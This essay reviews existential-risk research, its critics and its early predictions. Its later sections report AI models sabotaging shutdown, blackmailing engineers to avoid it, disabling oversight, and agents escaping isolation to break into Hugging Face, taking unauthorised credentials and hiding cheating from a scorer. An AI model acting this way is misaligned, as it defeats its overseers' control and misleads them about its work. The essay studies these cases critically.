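Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, who work on literature and the environment, wrote *Calamity Theory* (2021), the book that contains *Endgame Philosophy*. They object that the founders argue through lists and classifications, which they say lead readers to pass too quickly over the assumptions. They also think the field treats probability as a starting point for speculation. Bostrom, for example, ranked his "bangs" by likelihood without calculating anything.

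Schuster and Woods's main complaint is about history. Bostrom classed genocide as a local risk because it destroys one people and leaves the rest of humanity alive. They answer that people who commit genocide are trying to remake humanity permanently, which comes close to Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. They cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others dread from climate change, including ruined ecosystems and forced relocation.

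Schuster and Woods also repeated a comparison that Bostrom liked to make. In 2013 he reported that a database listed 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on "human extinction". In a similar search in 2020, they found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, but 7,166 on genocide. They concluded that he had overlooked relevant research by searching for his own terms.

More data wouldn't fully satisfy Schuster and Woods. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, another chapter of their book, starts from existentialism, a philosophical tradition concerned with what it is like to live as a vulnerable, mortal person. It argues that no outside observer can capture this completely, and that reducing existential risk makes sense only when people confront actual suffering, such as that caused by colonialism and racism. A better climate model could neither support nor refute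 that claim. In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, they acknowledged that the field was changing fast and that their book concentrates on its early form.

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker uses long-run statistics to argue that life has become safer. He treats nuclear war and climate change as serious problems that people can solve, but he distrusts more exotic scenarios because people can invent any number of them, while attention and money are limited. He also argues that false alarms can do harm, as with the imagined "missile gap" that fuelled the nuclear arms race and the hypothetical weapons that the US government cited when it invaded Iraq in 2003. On AI, he argues that engineers build machines gradually and test them, and that a system intelligent enough to take over the world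 would be unlikely to ruin it by misunderstanding an instruction.

Pinker thinks the field exaggerates danger and would have researchers study trends. Cremer and Kemp think the field misses much of the danger by studying hazards separately, and they would have researchers study how societies break down. Schuster and Woods distrust the detached overview of society that both approaches involve.

### Whether armchair tools can test the claims

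The field's conclusions about what to do depend on facts. Parfit's answer about the 99% war depends on the survivors' chances of recovering, and Bostrom's arithmetic depends on how dangerous later centuries will be. Some of the founders' claims are conditional, such as the claim that extinction would be much worse than the 99% war if the war's survivors would recover. Philosophers can defend such a claim without new evidence, but they can't use it to set priorities without the relevant facts.

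The critics are right that definitions and imagined cases can't confirm a claim about the world. But these tools can expose bad inferences, including inferences from data, so a researcher who gave them up would make more mistakes in using the evidence. Thomas found a mistake in the anthropic-shadow argument without any new fossil evidence, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used simple algebra to find a gap in the colliders' safety reports. Cremer and Kemp's own paper is armchair work too, since they define terms, look for inconsistencies and rely on other people's findings.

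Pinker goes further, because he thinks imagined scenarios can mislead. The field's founders had raised similar concerns. In 2002 Bostrom warned of a "good-story bias", in which people may overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good entertainment because much of what they know about the future comes from films and novels. The 2008 collection he edited with Ćirković includes a chapter by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on biases in judging global risks. It covers the conjunction fallacy, in which added detail makes a story seem more likely although it cannot make it more likely. In a 1982 experiment, one group of forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than another group gave to the break alone.

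Suppose a story about an AI catastrophe has five steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before. The whole story has a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%, however convincing it sounds. But if there are ten such independent stories, the chance that at least one comes true is about 27%. Refuting one story therefore does not show that a catastrophe is unlikely. The 50% figures are guesses, however, so telling ten stories does not show that it is likely.

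Bostrom used his warning mainly to argue that people underestimate sudden extinction because it would make a dull film, with no heroes or survivors. The warning applies equally to his own subject, since a superintelligent machine that turns on its makers is a much better story than a trade crisis after two bad harvests. Schuster and Woods complain that he alternates between biases that make us underestimate risks and biases that make us overestimate them, without saying how this affects his list. They have a point, because knowing about a bias is a reason to use a procedure that might correct it, such as structured questioning of experts, and in 2002 he relied on his own judgement.

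The statistics that Pinker prefers also have limits. In 2016 Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb criticised his earlier claim that war was in decline, arguing that the deadliest wars are too rare for a few peaceful decades to prove much. If wars as deadly as the Second World War came once a century on average, there would still be about a 45% chance of going 80 years without one. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered the point about engineers testing their machines by saying that people won't work on making AI safe unless somebody points out the dangers. Imagining a failure can give engineers a reason to test for it, even when it is poor evidence that the failure will happen.

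### Which disciplines the field used

The founders did draw on science. Bostrom borrowed from astronomy, and the 2008 collection has chapters by specialists on volcanoes, comets, pandemics and climate. Schuster and Woods said in their interview that very few people in the field mention animal extinction, although it is an obvious source of evidence about how species disappear. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did use it when they compared their limit on the human extinction rate with the rates for other mammals.

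The early field was much weaker on how societies respond to disaster, which usually determines whether a catastrophe becomes an existential one.

Schuster and Woods's complaint about history is useful even to someone who rejects their philosophy. Bostrom, for example, could keep his definition of existential risk and still study the histories of colonised peoples. Many of these peoples lost most of their population to disease and violence, and their descendants know a good deal about which institutions and skills survived. Their histories are evidence about recovery from near-destruction, and they are the closest real counterpart to Parfit's 99% war. They are an imperfect guide to a worldwide disaster, because the rest of the world carried on and often continued to harm the survivors.

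Cremer and Kemp use citation counts as a sign that the newer methods had made little impression. By May 2021, Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 together had 1,046 citations, while the 2018 paper by Liu, Lauta and Maas on vulnerability and exposure had 24. They call the comparison imperfect, and the older papers did have far longer to collect citations. Dividing by the years since publication gives an average of roughly 39 a year for each of Bostrom's papers and 8 for the 2018 paper. This reduces the gap from a factor of more than 40 to about 5, which is still large.

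The field has since widened, in what Beard and Torres call its third wave. In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) imagined different futures for their own research community and called for more thought about how it could tell whether it was making progress. Their group included a member of the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies. The charge of neglecting other disciplines, especially the social sciences, is therefore largely right about the field's first fifteen years but less accurate today.

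### Why AI came before climate change

Cremer and Kemp's most serious claim is that the field's priorities reflect its members' assumptions, with AI as the main example. The obvious reply is that having more evidence about a hazard doesn't make it more dangerous. The risk from asteroids is one of the best understood, and it is small. Good evidence about climate change might likewise show that it is very unlikely to end humanity.

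John Halstead argues this at length. Cremer and Kemp had criticised his earlier work on the subject for not defining existential risk. In his book-length report *Climate change and longtermism* (2022), which he sent to expert reviewers, Halstead estimated the chance that climate change would indirectly cause an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 100,000, and said he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000.

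But the climate data are much better for moderate warming than for the extremes. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp and colleagues), also published in 2022, argued that scientists had neglected warming of 3°C or more and the famines, wars and other crises it might set off. *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues 2022), which answered two scholars' response to that paper, added that such extreme risks need to be assessed in a legitimate and democratic way. If the worst cases are poorly understood, Halstead's low figure is less secure than it looks, and anyone who wants to know whether climate change could be terminal has to imagine pathways too, so the contrast with AI is one of degree.

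The ranking depends so much on judgement that two people with the same evidence can reach opposite results. Suppose we know that one hazard has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending humanity. A second hazard is poorly understood, and its chance might be 1 in 10 or zero. Someone who is 1% confident in the higher figure should put the second risk at 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the first. Someone who is only one-in-a-million confident should put it at 1 in 10 million, well below the first. The possibility of a large risk is a good reason to study the second hazard, but how much to spend on it now depends on a level of confidence that neither person can support very well.

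Fields with plenty of data also have to make such choices. Stern's review discounted future losses at about 1.4% a year, so a trillion dollars of damage a century from now counted as roughly $250 billion today. William Nordhaus, another leading climate economist, thought the rate should reflect market returns and used a much higher one. At 4%, the same damage counts as about $20 billion. Economists who agree about the climate can therefore disagree by a factor of more than ten about what preventing the damage is worth. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always involve values and that studying unseen dangers will always involve speculation, but they ask researchers to speculate less and to state their assumptions.

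Ord does fairly well by that standard. *In Optimism Lies Urgency*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, counts more than 60 uses of the word "uncertainty" in *The Precipice*, and Ord himself made the admission about AI that his critics quote.

Cremer and Kemp observe that existential-risk researchers often recommend stopping dangerous biological experiments but seldom recommend stopping AI. They suspect that this may be because AI is central to the future the field's founders hoped for, though they also consider that researchers may think a ban on biological work would be easier to achieve. Their evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and the pattern has since weakened. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, one of the field's main organisations, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems.

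There is some evidence that money discouraged dissent. Cremer wrote on the forum that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication because they feared offending wealthy donors. She added that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fear was justified, and several grantmakers replied publicly that such criticism wouldn't count against anyone. Even an unfounded fear could keep people from challenging shared assumptions, but it wouldn't show that the assumptions about AI were false.

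Cremer and Kemp's argument supports a narrower claim than the one they make. Where evidence was thin, the founders' judgement largely determined how they ranked the risks, and a different group of careful people might have ranked them differently. Cremer and Kemp's evidence doesn't establish that a wish for a technological utopia led the founders to put AI first. The case about AI also no longer has to rest on imagination as much as it did in 2021, since researchers can now run experiments on working systems, such as the 2025 games in which a weaker AI tried to oversee a stronger one.

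## The argument that unprecedented risks call for it

Defenders of the armchair method can grant that definitions and imagined cases don't confirm claims about the world. Their reply is that research on existential risk has no better place to start:

1. An existential catastrophe has no past instances to count.
2. Nobody can learn to prevent one by trial and error.
3. Decisions about such risks can't wait for data.
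4. Without data, explicit reasoning about concepts and possibilities is better than silence or habit.

Bostrom argued in 2002 that people learned to deal with poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, after suffering them many times. With an existential disaster, he wrote, seeing what happens and then limiting the damage is "unworkable". He called instead for foresight and a willingness to act early and bear the moral and economic costs. He also suspected that our fear of such disasters is badly calibrated because nobody has witnessed one.

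Ord agrees in *The Precipice* that humanity can't rely on trial and error with these risks. A technology that might end humanity can't have a trial period like the one cars had. Nobody knew how dangerous cars would be when they first appeared, but after millions of miles of driving, anyone could work out the risk from the accident figures and decide whether the benefits were worth it.

### What smaller events can teach

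Almost by definition, there are no past human extinctions to count, but the steps that might lead to one can leave records, as engineers found when they built fault trees for rare accidents. Bostrom himself cited one such step in 2002, an Australian pest-control experiment that accidentally produced an unusually deadly mouse virus.

Near misses are another source of evidence. In November 1979, American early-warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Suppose a country has had ten serious false alarms in 50 years and none has led to war. If each alarm had a 26% chance of starting a war, there would be only a 5% chance that all ten would pass without one, so the true figure is probably lower. But if the chance were 5% per alarm, the clean record would be unsurprising, and at the same rate of alarms there would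 still be about a 64% chance of an accidental war in the next century. Near misses are therefore good evidence of how often dangerous sequences of events begin, but much weaker evidence of how often they would end in catastrophe.

People can learn a good deal from smaller disasters too. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, climate modellers predicted that its haze would cool the world by about half a degree, and temperature records showed that they were right. The same kind of modelling helps researchers estimate the effects of much larger eruptions. After an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its rules on approving diagnostic tests, and it was able to test for COVID-19 on a large scale within weeks.

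Beard and Torres ask how people who have known only ripples can understand tidal waves. The answer depends on whether the larger event would work in the same way as the smaller ones. Volcanic haze blocks sunlight in any amount, though its effects don't grow in exact proportion. The South Korean lesson is less likely to apply to a larger catastrophe, because the country could rely on working trade and industry while it responded. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for questions about the late stages of a catastrophe, such as whether survivors could rebuild, and about technologies that don't yet exist.

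### Deciding before the data arrive

In 1974 molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, although nobody had been harmed. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram 2023) quotes Berg's recollection that there were no concrete data on health risks, but also "no data absolving the planned experiments of any risk". As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines in 1975.

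The defence is right that Berg and his colleagues had to reason before they had the evidence. But their decision was temporary and gave them time to think. Whether a larger decision can wait for data depends on how soon the danger could arrive and how much would be lost by holding back in the meantime.

A decision-maker can also do without probabilities. The philosopher Gregor Betz, who has written about climate policy, recommends reasoning from what is possible. Scientists can show that some scenarios are consistent with everything they know and that others are not. Many more have been described, but nobody has shown whether they could happen. A cautious planner might look for a policy with tolerable results in every scenario that scientists haven't ruled out, while a less cautious one might consider only those that scientists have shown to be possible.

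Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses computers to test policies in many possible futures and find where each policy fails. The figures in this small invented example are a government's losses in billions of dollars, including the cost of the policy.

| Policy | No disaster | Two years of volcanic haze | Five years of smoke after a nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
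| Do nothing | 0 | 600 | 900 |
| Better eruption forecasts | 2 | 400 | 900 |
| Food reserves | 20 | 150 | 300 |

If the government won't accept a loss above $500 billion in any of these futures, it should choose the food reserves, and it can decide this without estimating how likely a nuclear war is. The choice still implies that a disaster isn't absurdly improbable, since otherwise the $20 billion would be wasted.

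The assessment also depends on which futures are listed. If nobody has thought of a crop disease that spoils stored grain, the reserves will look safer than they are. Somebody has to imagine that possibility, and statistics on past harvests may not suggest it. Betz's method and robust decision-making therefore reduce the need for guessed probabilities but increase the need for people who are good at thinking of possibilities.

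### Currie's case for speculative science

The philosopher of science Adrian Currie makes the most developed argument for this kind of imagination in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*. He worries that science as now organised isn't creative enough to study existential risk.

Currie uses "creativity" to mean a willingness to try solutions far from the ones people already expect to work. Most people asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 say 9. Someone searching more widely might try 11, since the sequence could also be 1 followed by the odd prime numbers. Currie calls a search that stays close to existing expectations "cold" and one that makes large jumps "hot". Cold searches are often efficient, and he doesn't object to them in general. But he thinks peer review, grants that require predictable results and a shortage of permanent jobs push scientists towards cold searches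 even when the problem needs a different approach.

Currie thinks existential risk is such a problem for three reasons. First, new technologies create unprecedented dangers. Second, the systems involved are "wild", meaning that their parts depend on one another and outside shocks keep disturbing them. For example, an extreme solar flare could knock out satellites and temporarily remove the ozone layer, and the effects on trade, health and politics would interact. Third, researchers don't know which dangers belong on their list, or even which disciplines will matter.

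Currie's model is palaeontology, where researchers also have little evidence and can't repeat the event. Palaeontologists tell stories about how an extinct animal lived, then look for traces that should exist if the story is true. They use whatever methods suit the case and draw partial analogies with living animals. Speculation helps them partly by suggesting what to look for next. Currie also compares the field with conservation biology, whose practitioners often have to recommend action before they are comfortable with the evidence.

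He acknowledges that a young science of extreme risks will get many things wrong in public. Governments might take its early guesses too seriously and act rashly, or people might stop listening after a string of apparent false alarms.

This is a good argument for speculation, but it doesn't favour philosophers in particular. Currie wants a science that is "multi-disciplinary, pluralistic, opportunistic". He also applies his definition of creativity to whole communities, and points out that cautious researchers can explore many possibilities between them if they start from very different assumptions. An immunologist, a grain trader and a historian might do so without any of them being especially bold. A few imaginative philosophers who share a moral outlook and read the same books could easily explore fewer. Speculation also has to be tested eventually. Palaeontologists can check their stories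 against bones, but there may be no comparable evidence for a story about the distant future.

### Mirror life

Biologists have recently had to reason about a danger that has no track record. Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed units and their DNA from right-handed ones. Mirror organisms do not exist, but they would have all of these molecules reversed.

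Ireland (2026) recounts in *Danger in the mirror* that a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life, and asked anyone who hoped to make one to consider this in detail before starting. The warning evidently didn't settle the matter, because in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to design and build mirror cells.

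In December 2024 a much larger group, 38 researchers from ten countries, returned to the question in the same journal with *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Many of them also worked on a 299-page technical report. The group included specialists in synthetic biology, immunology, plant and animal physiology, ecology, evolution and biosecurity. Some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the bacteria could pose a major risk.

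Adamala and colleagues inferred how mirror bacteria, which don't exist, might behave from what is known about existing molecules and organisms. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and experiments show that mirror proteins don't reliably provoke antibodies. The viruses that normally infect bacteria also depend on molecular shape, so mirror bacteria should resist them, and perhaps many predators as well. Mirror bacteria could find food in many places because enough nutrients have no handedness. If this is right, a mirror bacterium might spread like an invasive species with few enemies and cause lethal infections in many plants and animals, including people. The researchers wrote that they "cannot rule out" this outcome and gave no probability for it.

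Each step has some support, but an experiment on an isolated protein is only indirect evidence about a living cell. The steps also all depend on reversed molecules going largely unrecognised, which could work against the bacterium too. According to KZ24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers noted that reversal might help a mirror bacterium evade immunity but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Other researchers mentioned in Ireland's article point out that the sugars immune systems use to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones already vary in handedness between species.

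"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. It proposed no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules, which might make longer-lasting drugs. The recommendation against mirror organisms is close to a robust decision, because chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways, and giving up mirror bacteria would sacrifice little even if the fears proved mistaken. The choice is harder for intermediate tools that could help drug makers but would also bring mirror life closer.

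Critics concentrate on this earlier research. Ting Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, called for an effort to bridge the opposing views. Zhu's laboratory makes mirror molecules, and in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* he says that creating whole organisms "lies far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think a broad moratorium on early-stage work would be premature and don't want speculation to guide decisions. But their objection largely doesn't apply to the narrower ban on building mirror bacteria, which would still allow people to make mirror drugs.

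Scientific bodies have mostly supported caution. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and in March 2026, ECOticias reports, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to agree on limits. The US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records less agreement. It summarises a September 2025 workshop, requested by a fund associated with the *Science* authors, and does not present a consensus. One participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another noted that opinions varied widely on how the immune system would respond.

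Governments have moved more slowly. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advised American policymakers to start work on laws and treaties at once because these take so long. But at the end of July, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) said that governments had not yet set out a policy response.

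How long they can wait is disputed. In 2024 the *Science* paper estimated that mirror life was at least a decade away. After biologists met in Singapore to discuss the danger, Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) reported that mirror life, which had seemed possible within 15 years, might come sooner.

There is still time to collect some evidence. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that checking whether immune systems would detect mirror bacteria "shouldn't be hard" with a laboratory and funding. His centre has listed experiments that wouldn't bring anyone closer to making the bacteria. Currie hopes speculation will lead to this kind of work, in which people break a frightening story into questions they can test in a laboratory.

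The mirror-life case is better evidence that speculation is needed than that philosophers should lead it. Researchers had no past cases to count and couldn't safely learn from a mistake, so somebody had to reason about an organism that didn't exist. But the people who did so knew which parts of the scenario existing experiments supported, and their colleagues could dispute each part. One might have guessed from Bostrom's urn that some future organism would be a black ball, but not which one. The *Science* paper doesn't mention philosophy among its authors' fields, and its argument doesn't require a definition of existential risk or a count of future lives.

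It does need a judgement about who bears the burden of proof, which immunology can't provide. Specialists can also leave out awkward questions. According to Sundaram, about 150 molecular biologists attended the Asilomar conference with a few lawyers and one bioethicist, and the agenda omitted both biological warfare and gene therapy.

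## How the early claims have fared

The founders' early speculation is now more than twenty years old, so some of it can be tested as Currie hoped. For each claim, it helps to know whether it was specific enough to be proved wrong, what has happened since, and whether it came from conceptual reasoning or from other people's science. The source matters because if a philosopher repeats an epidemiologist's warning and it comes true, most of the credit belongs to the epidemiologist.

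Claims about extinction itself are almost impossible to check this way. If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to record it, and surviving for a few decades is only weak evidence against the pessimists. If Bostrom's 25% chance of existential disaster applied to a single century at a constant rate, the chance of getting through the 24 years from 2002 to 2026 would still be 93%. If the risk for the century were only 1%, that chance would be 99.8%. Our survival therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.07. It is even weaker evidence against Bostrom's actual estimate, which had no time limit. Claims about the steps towards a catastrophe, such as whether a technology arrives and how it behaves, are more useful to check.

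### The ranking of 2002

Bostrom's 2002 paper ranks eleven "bangs", or sudden disasters, by how probable he thought each was to cause extinction:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered germ
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters
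9. Natural disease
10. An asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom called his ranking rough and offered it as "a basis for further discussion", without giving a probability for any individual risk. By 2020, Ord's estimates placed AI first and engineered pandemics close behind, with nuclear war far below them. This change of opinion doesn't prove that the earlier ranking was wrong.

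Some entries rest on checkable claims. Bostrom wrote that an asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, close to the once in 600,000 years that Ord used 18 years later. But both figures came from astronomers. The simulation entry came from Bostrom's own philosophical argument, and nothing since 2002 has made it more or less likely.

### Nanotechnology

The nanotechnology at the top of the list was molecular manufacturing, which would build objects atom by atom. Bostrom thought a mature form of it could produce bacteria-sized robots that fed on dirt or living things and copied themselves. He thought a malicious person could release them to eat the biosphere, and he expected the robots to be considerably easier to develop than a defence against them. He also feared an arms race between states that had the technology.

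These ideas came from speculative engineering. Drexler had made them famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he called the accidental version "gray goo". Bostrom first presented his paper at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology. The audience knew the subject well but was also unusually likely to expect the technology to arrive.

Drexler revised the scenario in 2004 in "Safe exponential manufacturing", a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix. They argued that molecular manufacturing didn't need free-roaming replicators. A factory could contain fixed machinery that made products, including parts for another factory, but couldn't move about or live off natural materials. Someone could still build a dangerous replicator on purpose, but it would be difficult and there would be little reason to. Drexler and Phoenix thought other weapons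 would be easier to make and more attractive to governments. Drexler told the journal *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

This revision only partly undermines Bostrom's ranking. He had already placed accidents five places below deliberate misuse, because engineers could design replicators that needed a rare chemical or stopped working if they mutated. The revision weakens his main scenario, a malicious release, but not his arms-race scenario. Phoenix and Treder (2008), in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, likewise ranked misuse of the technology's products first and accidental release second.

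The more serious problem for the ranking is that the technology hasn't arrived. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such manufacturing would work. Chemists have since made progress with moving parts built from single molecules, and three of them won the 2016 Nobel Prize for this work. In 2017 a team in Manchester reported a molecular machine that chemists could program to make any of four versions of a molecule. But nobody is known to have built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that can survive outdoors.

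Bostrom gave no date, so this doesn't refute him. He still named molecular nanotechnology alongside machine intelligence among the biggest risks in an interview with the journalist Ross Andersen (2012). Respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey had also rated the two equally likely to cause extinction. By 2020, Ord gave nanotechnology no estimate of its own. AI had advanced much faster, though no experiment had shown that replicators were impossible.

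The ranking mattered because Bostrom based policy recommendations on it. He argued that responsible states might have to attack a country that refused to regulate assemblers. He also wanted superintelligence to come early, partly because it could help design defences against nanotechnology and so shorten the dangerous period before those defences were ready. If assemblers are far off, that reason for hurrying is much weaker, but the danger from superintelligence is just as great.

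### Machines that resist being switched off

In his entry on superintelligence, Bostrom imagined a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a more general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A robot whose only goal is to play good chess can't play if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has reasons to copy itself and acquire resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding the logic.

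Bostrom (2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because those are useful for almost any final goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he used it to argue that catastrophe was the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine.

The argument is almost entirely conceptual and predates any system capable enough to test it on. It is also hard to refute, because Omohundro said the drives would appear in "sufficiently advanced" systems "unless explicitly counteracted". If a system lets people switch it off, a defender can say that it isn't advanced enough or that its makers trained the drive out of it.

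Philosophers have since looked for gaps in the reasoning. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He found that it would be biased towards preserving its desires, as Bostrom had expected, and towards choices that leave less to chance. But he thought these results only weakly supported Bostrom's conclusion about catastrophe. One objection is that Gallow's models leave out the relevant kind of action, such as gathering resources now to be in a better position later. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that getting from a useful subgoal to catastrophic resistance requires substantial further assumptions.

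By 2025, researchers could test the prediction on language models. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that they would be shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown, in some cases even when Palisade had told them to allow it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that the rate of sabotage differed between companies' models, which suggests that the behaviour depends on training and isn't inherent to language models. In another study, Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed sixteen models in simulated workplaces, and many resorted to blackmail when they faced shutdown and had compromising information about the engineer responsible.

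*Existential Indifference* (2026) treats the blackmail as the kind of self-preservation Omohundro and Bostrom described, but also says that current models don't work out instrumental goals from final values by themselves. If that is right, the behaviour in the experiment matched Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction but had a different cause from the one they gave.

### The Hugging Face breach

The most striking evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when some AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't find out until a week later.

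*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. The report is based on a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

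In some ways this is what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their written reasoning shows they recognised that doing so was outside their assigned tasks. They attacked it as a means to another end, and along the way acquired internet access and credentials nobody had given them. Pinker doubted that an intelligent system would cause a disaster by misunderstanding an instruction, but these agents caused harm while understanding the limits of their tasks.

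But two of Omohundro's predictions fit these agents' behavior poorly. He expected almost all systems to protect their measure of success from corruption, whereas these agents put much of their effort into tricking the scorer. He could reply that the scorer belonged to OpenAI and that the agents really wanted a passing score. He also expected systems to protect themselves, but some agents agreed to end their runs early or risk failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Several had little to lose because they had concluded that they were likely to fail anyway, but the chess robot has no such reason to help other robots pass.

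### Are people reading too much into it?

A year before the breach, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had urged caution in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a jumble of 16 signs asking for an orange.

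Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers risk making the same mistakes, including relying on anecdotes, omitting control conditions and readily seeing human motives in models. In one well-known test, researchers told the model to achieve its goal at all costs and added that "nothing else matters", then reported that it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. The model may just have been following the instruction. Models also learn from text full of human schemes, so one that resists shutdown could be imitating a familiar story.

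Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, tested a similar explanation of Palisade's results in 2025. They found that the resistance disappeared when they made clear that the shutdown order took priority over finishing the problems. Palisade replied with further tests in which clearer instructions reduced the resistance but didn't remove it from every model. The wording therefore explains much of the behaviour, but apparently not all of it.

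The complaint that tests are contrived applies less to the breach, because nobody scripted it and the victim was a real company. Wijk and colleagues also drew on about 1,300 transcripts rather than a few anecdotes. However, the agents were already working on hacking tasks, so a break-in is less surprising than it would be from an agent booking flights. There was no control group, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

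Motives are the hardest part to establish. The first explanation, given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that the agents were stealing solutions to the test. Within weeks, Wijk and colleagues had concluded that the agents mostly wanted to understand the scorer. They inferred this largely from the agents' written reasoning, which can be misleading. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models often changed their answers after seeing a hint but mentioned the hint only 20% to 30% of the time. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", although they put a lot of work into hiding their cheating from the scorer.

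The early theorists also didn't foresee the kind of machine that would raise these questions. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to express their goals as precise utility functions, and Bostrom worried about programmers giving a machine the wrong goal. Language models instead learn from human writing, and their behaviour can change with the wording of a request. They could interpret ordinary instructions long before they could act for hours on their own. They also write out much of their reasoning, which gives investigators evidence, though not fully reliable evidence, that the early theorists had little reason to expect.

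### Pandemics

Bostrom ranked natural disease ninth and an engineered germ fifth. He wrote that travel, the food trade and city life might make a global pandemic more likely than ever, because a new disease could quickly reach much of the world's population. COVID-19 did that in 2020. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years, or 0.2% of humanity. The common threshold for a global catastrophe is 50 times higher, so this toll doesn't conflict with the low ranking.

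The warning about pandemics was correct but not original. Epidemiologists had been making it for decades, and the historical record alone would have justified it. Between 1889 and 2008, four flu-like pandemics each killed roughly a million people or more, about one every 30 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more by 2100 was about 95%. The median answer in the 2008 Oxford survey, taken at a conference on global catastrophe, was only 60%, a worse estimate than the historical rate would have given.

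In the early 2000s Rees made a much more specific prediction, that by 2020 an act of bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties. Pinker later bet against him. COVID-19 caused well over a million casualties before the deadline, but Rees is right only if the virus came from a laboratory. Experts still disagree about whether it did, so the prediction remains unsettled despite its number and deadline.

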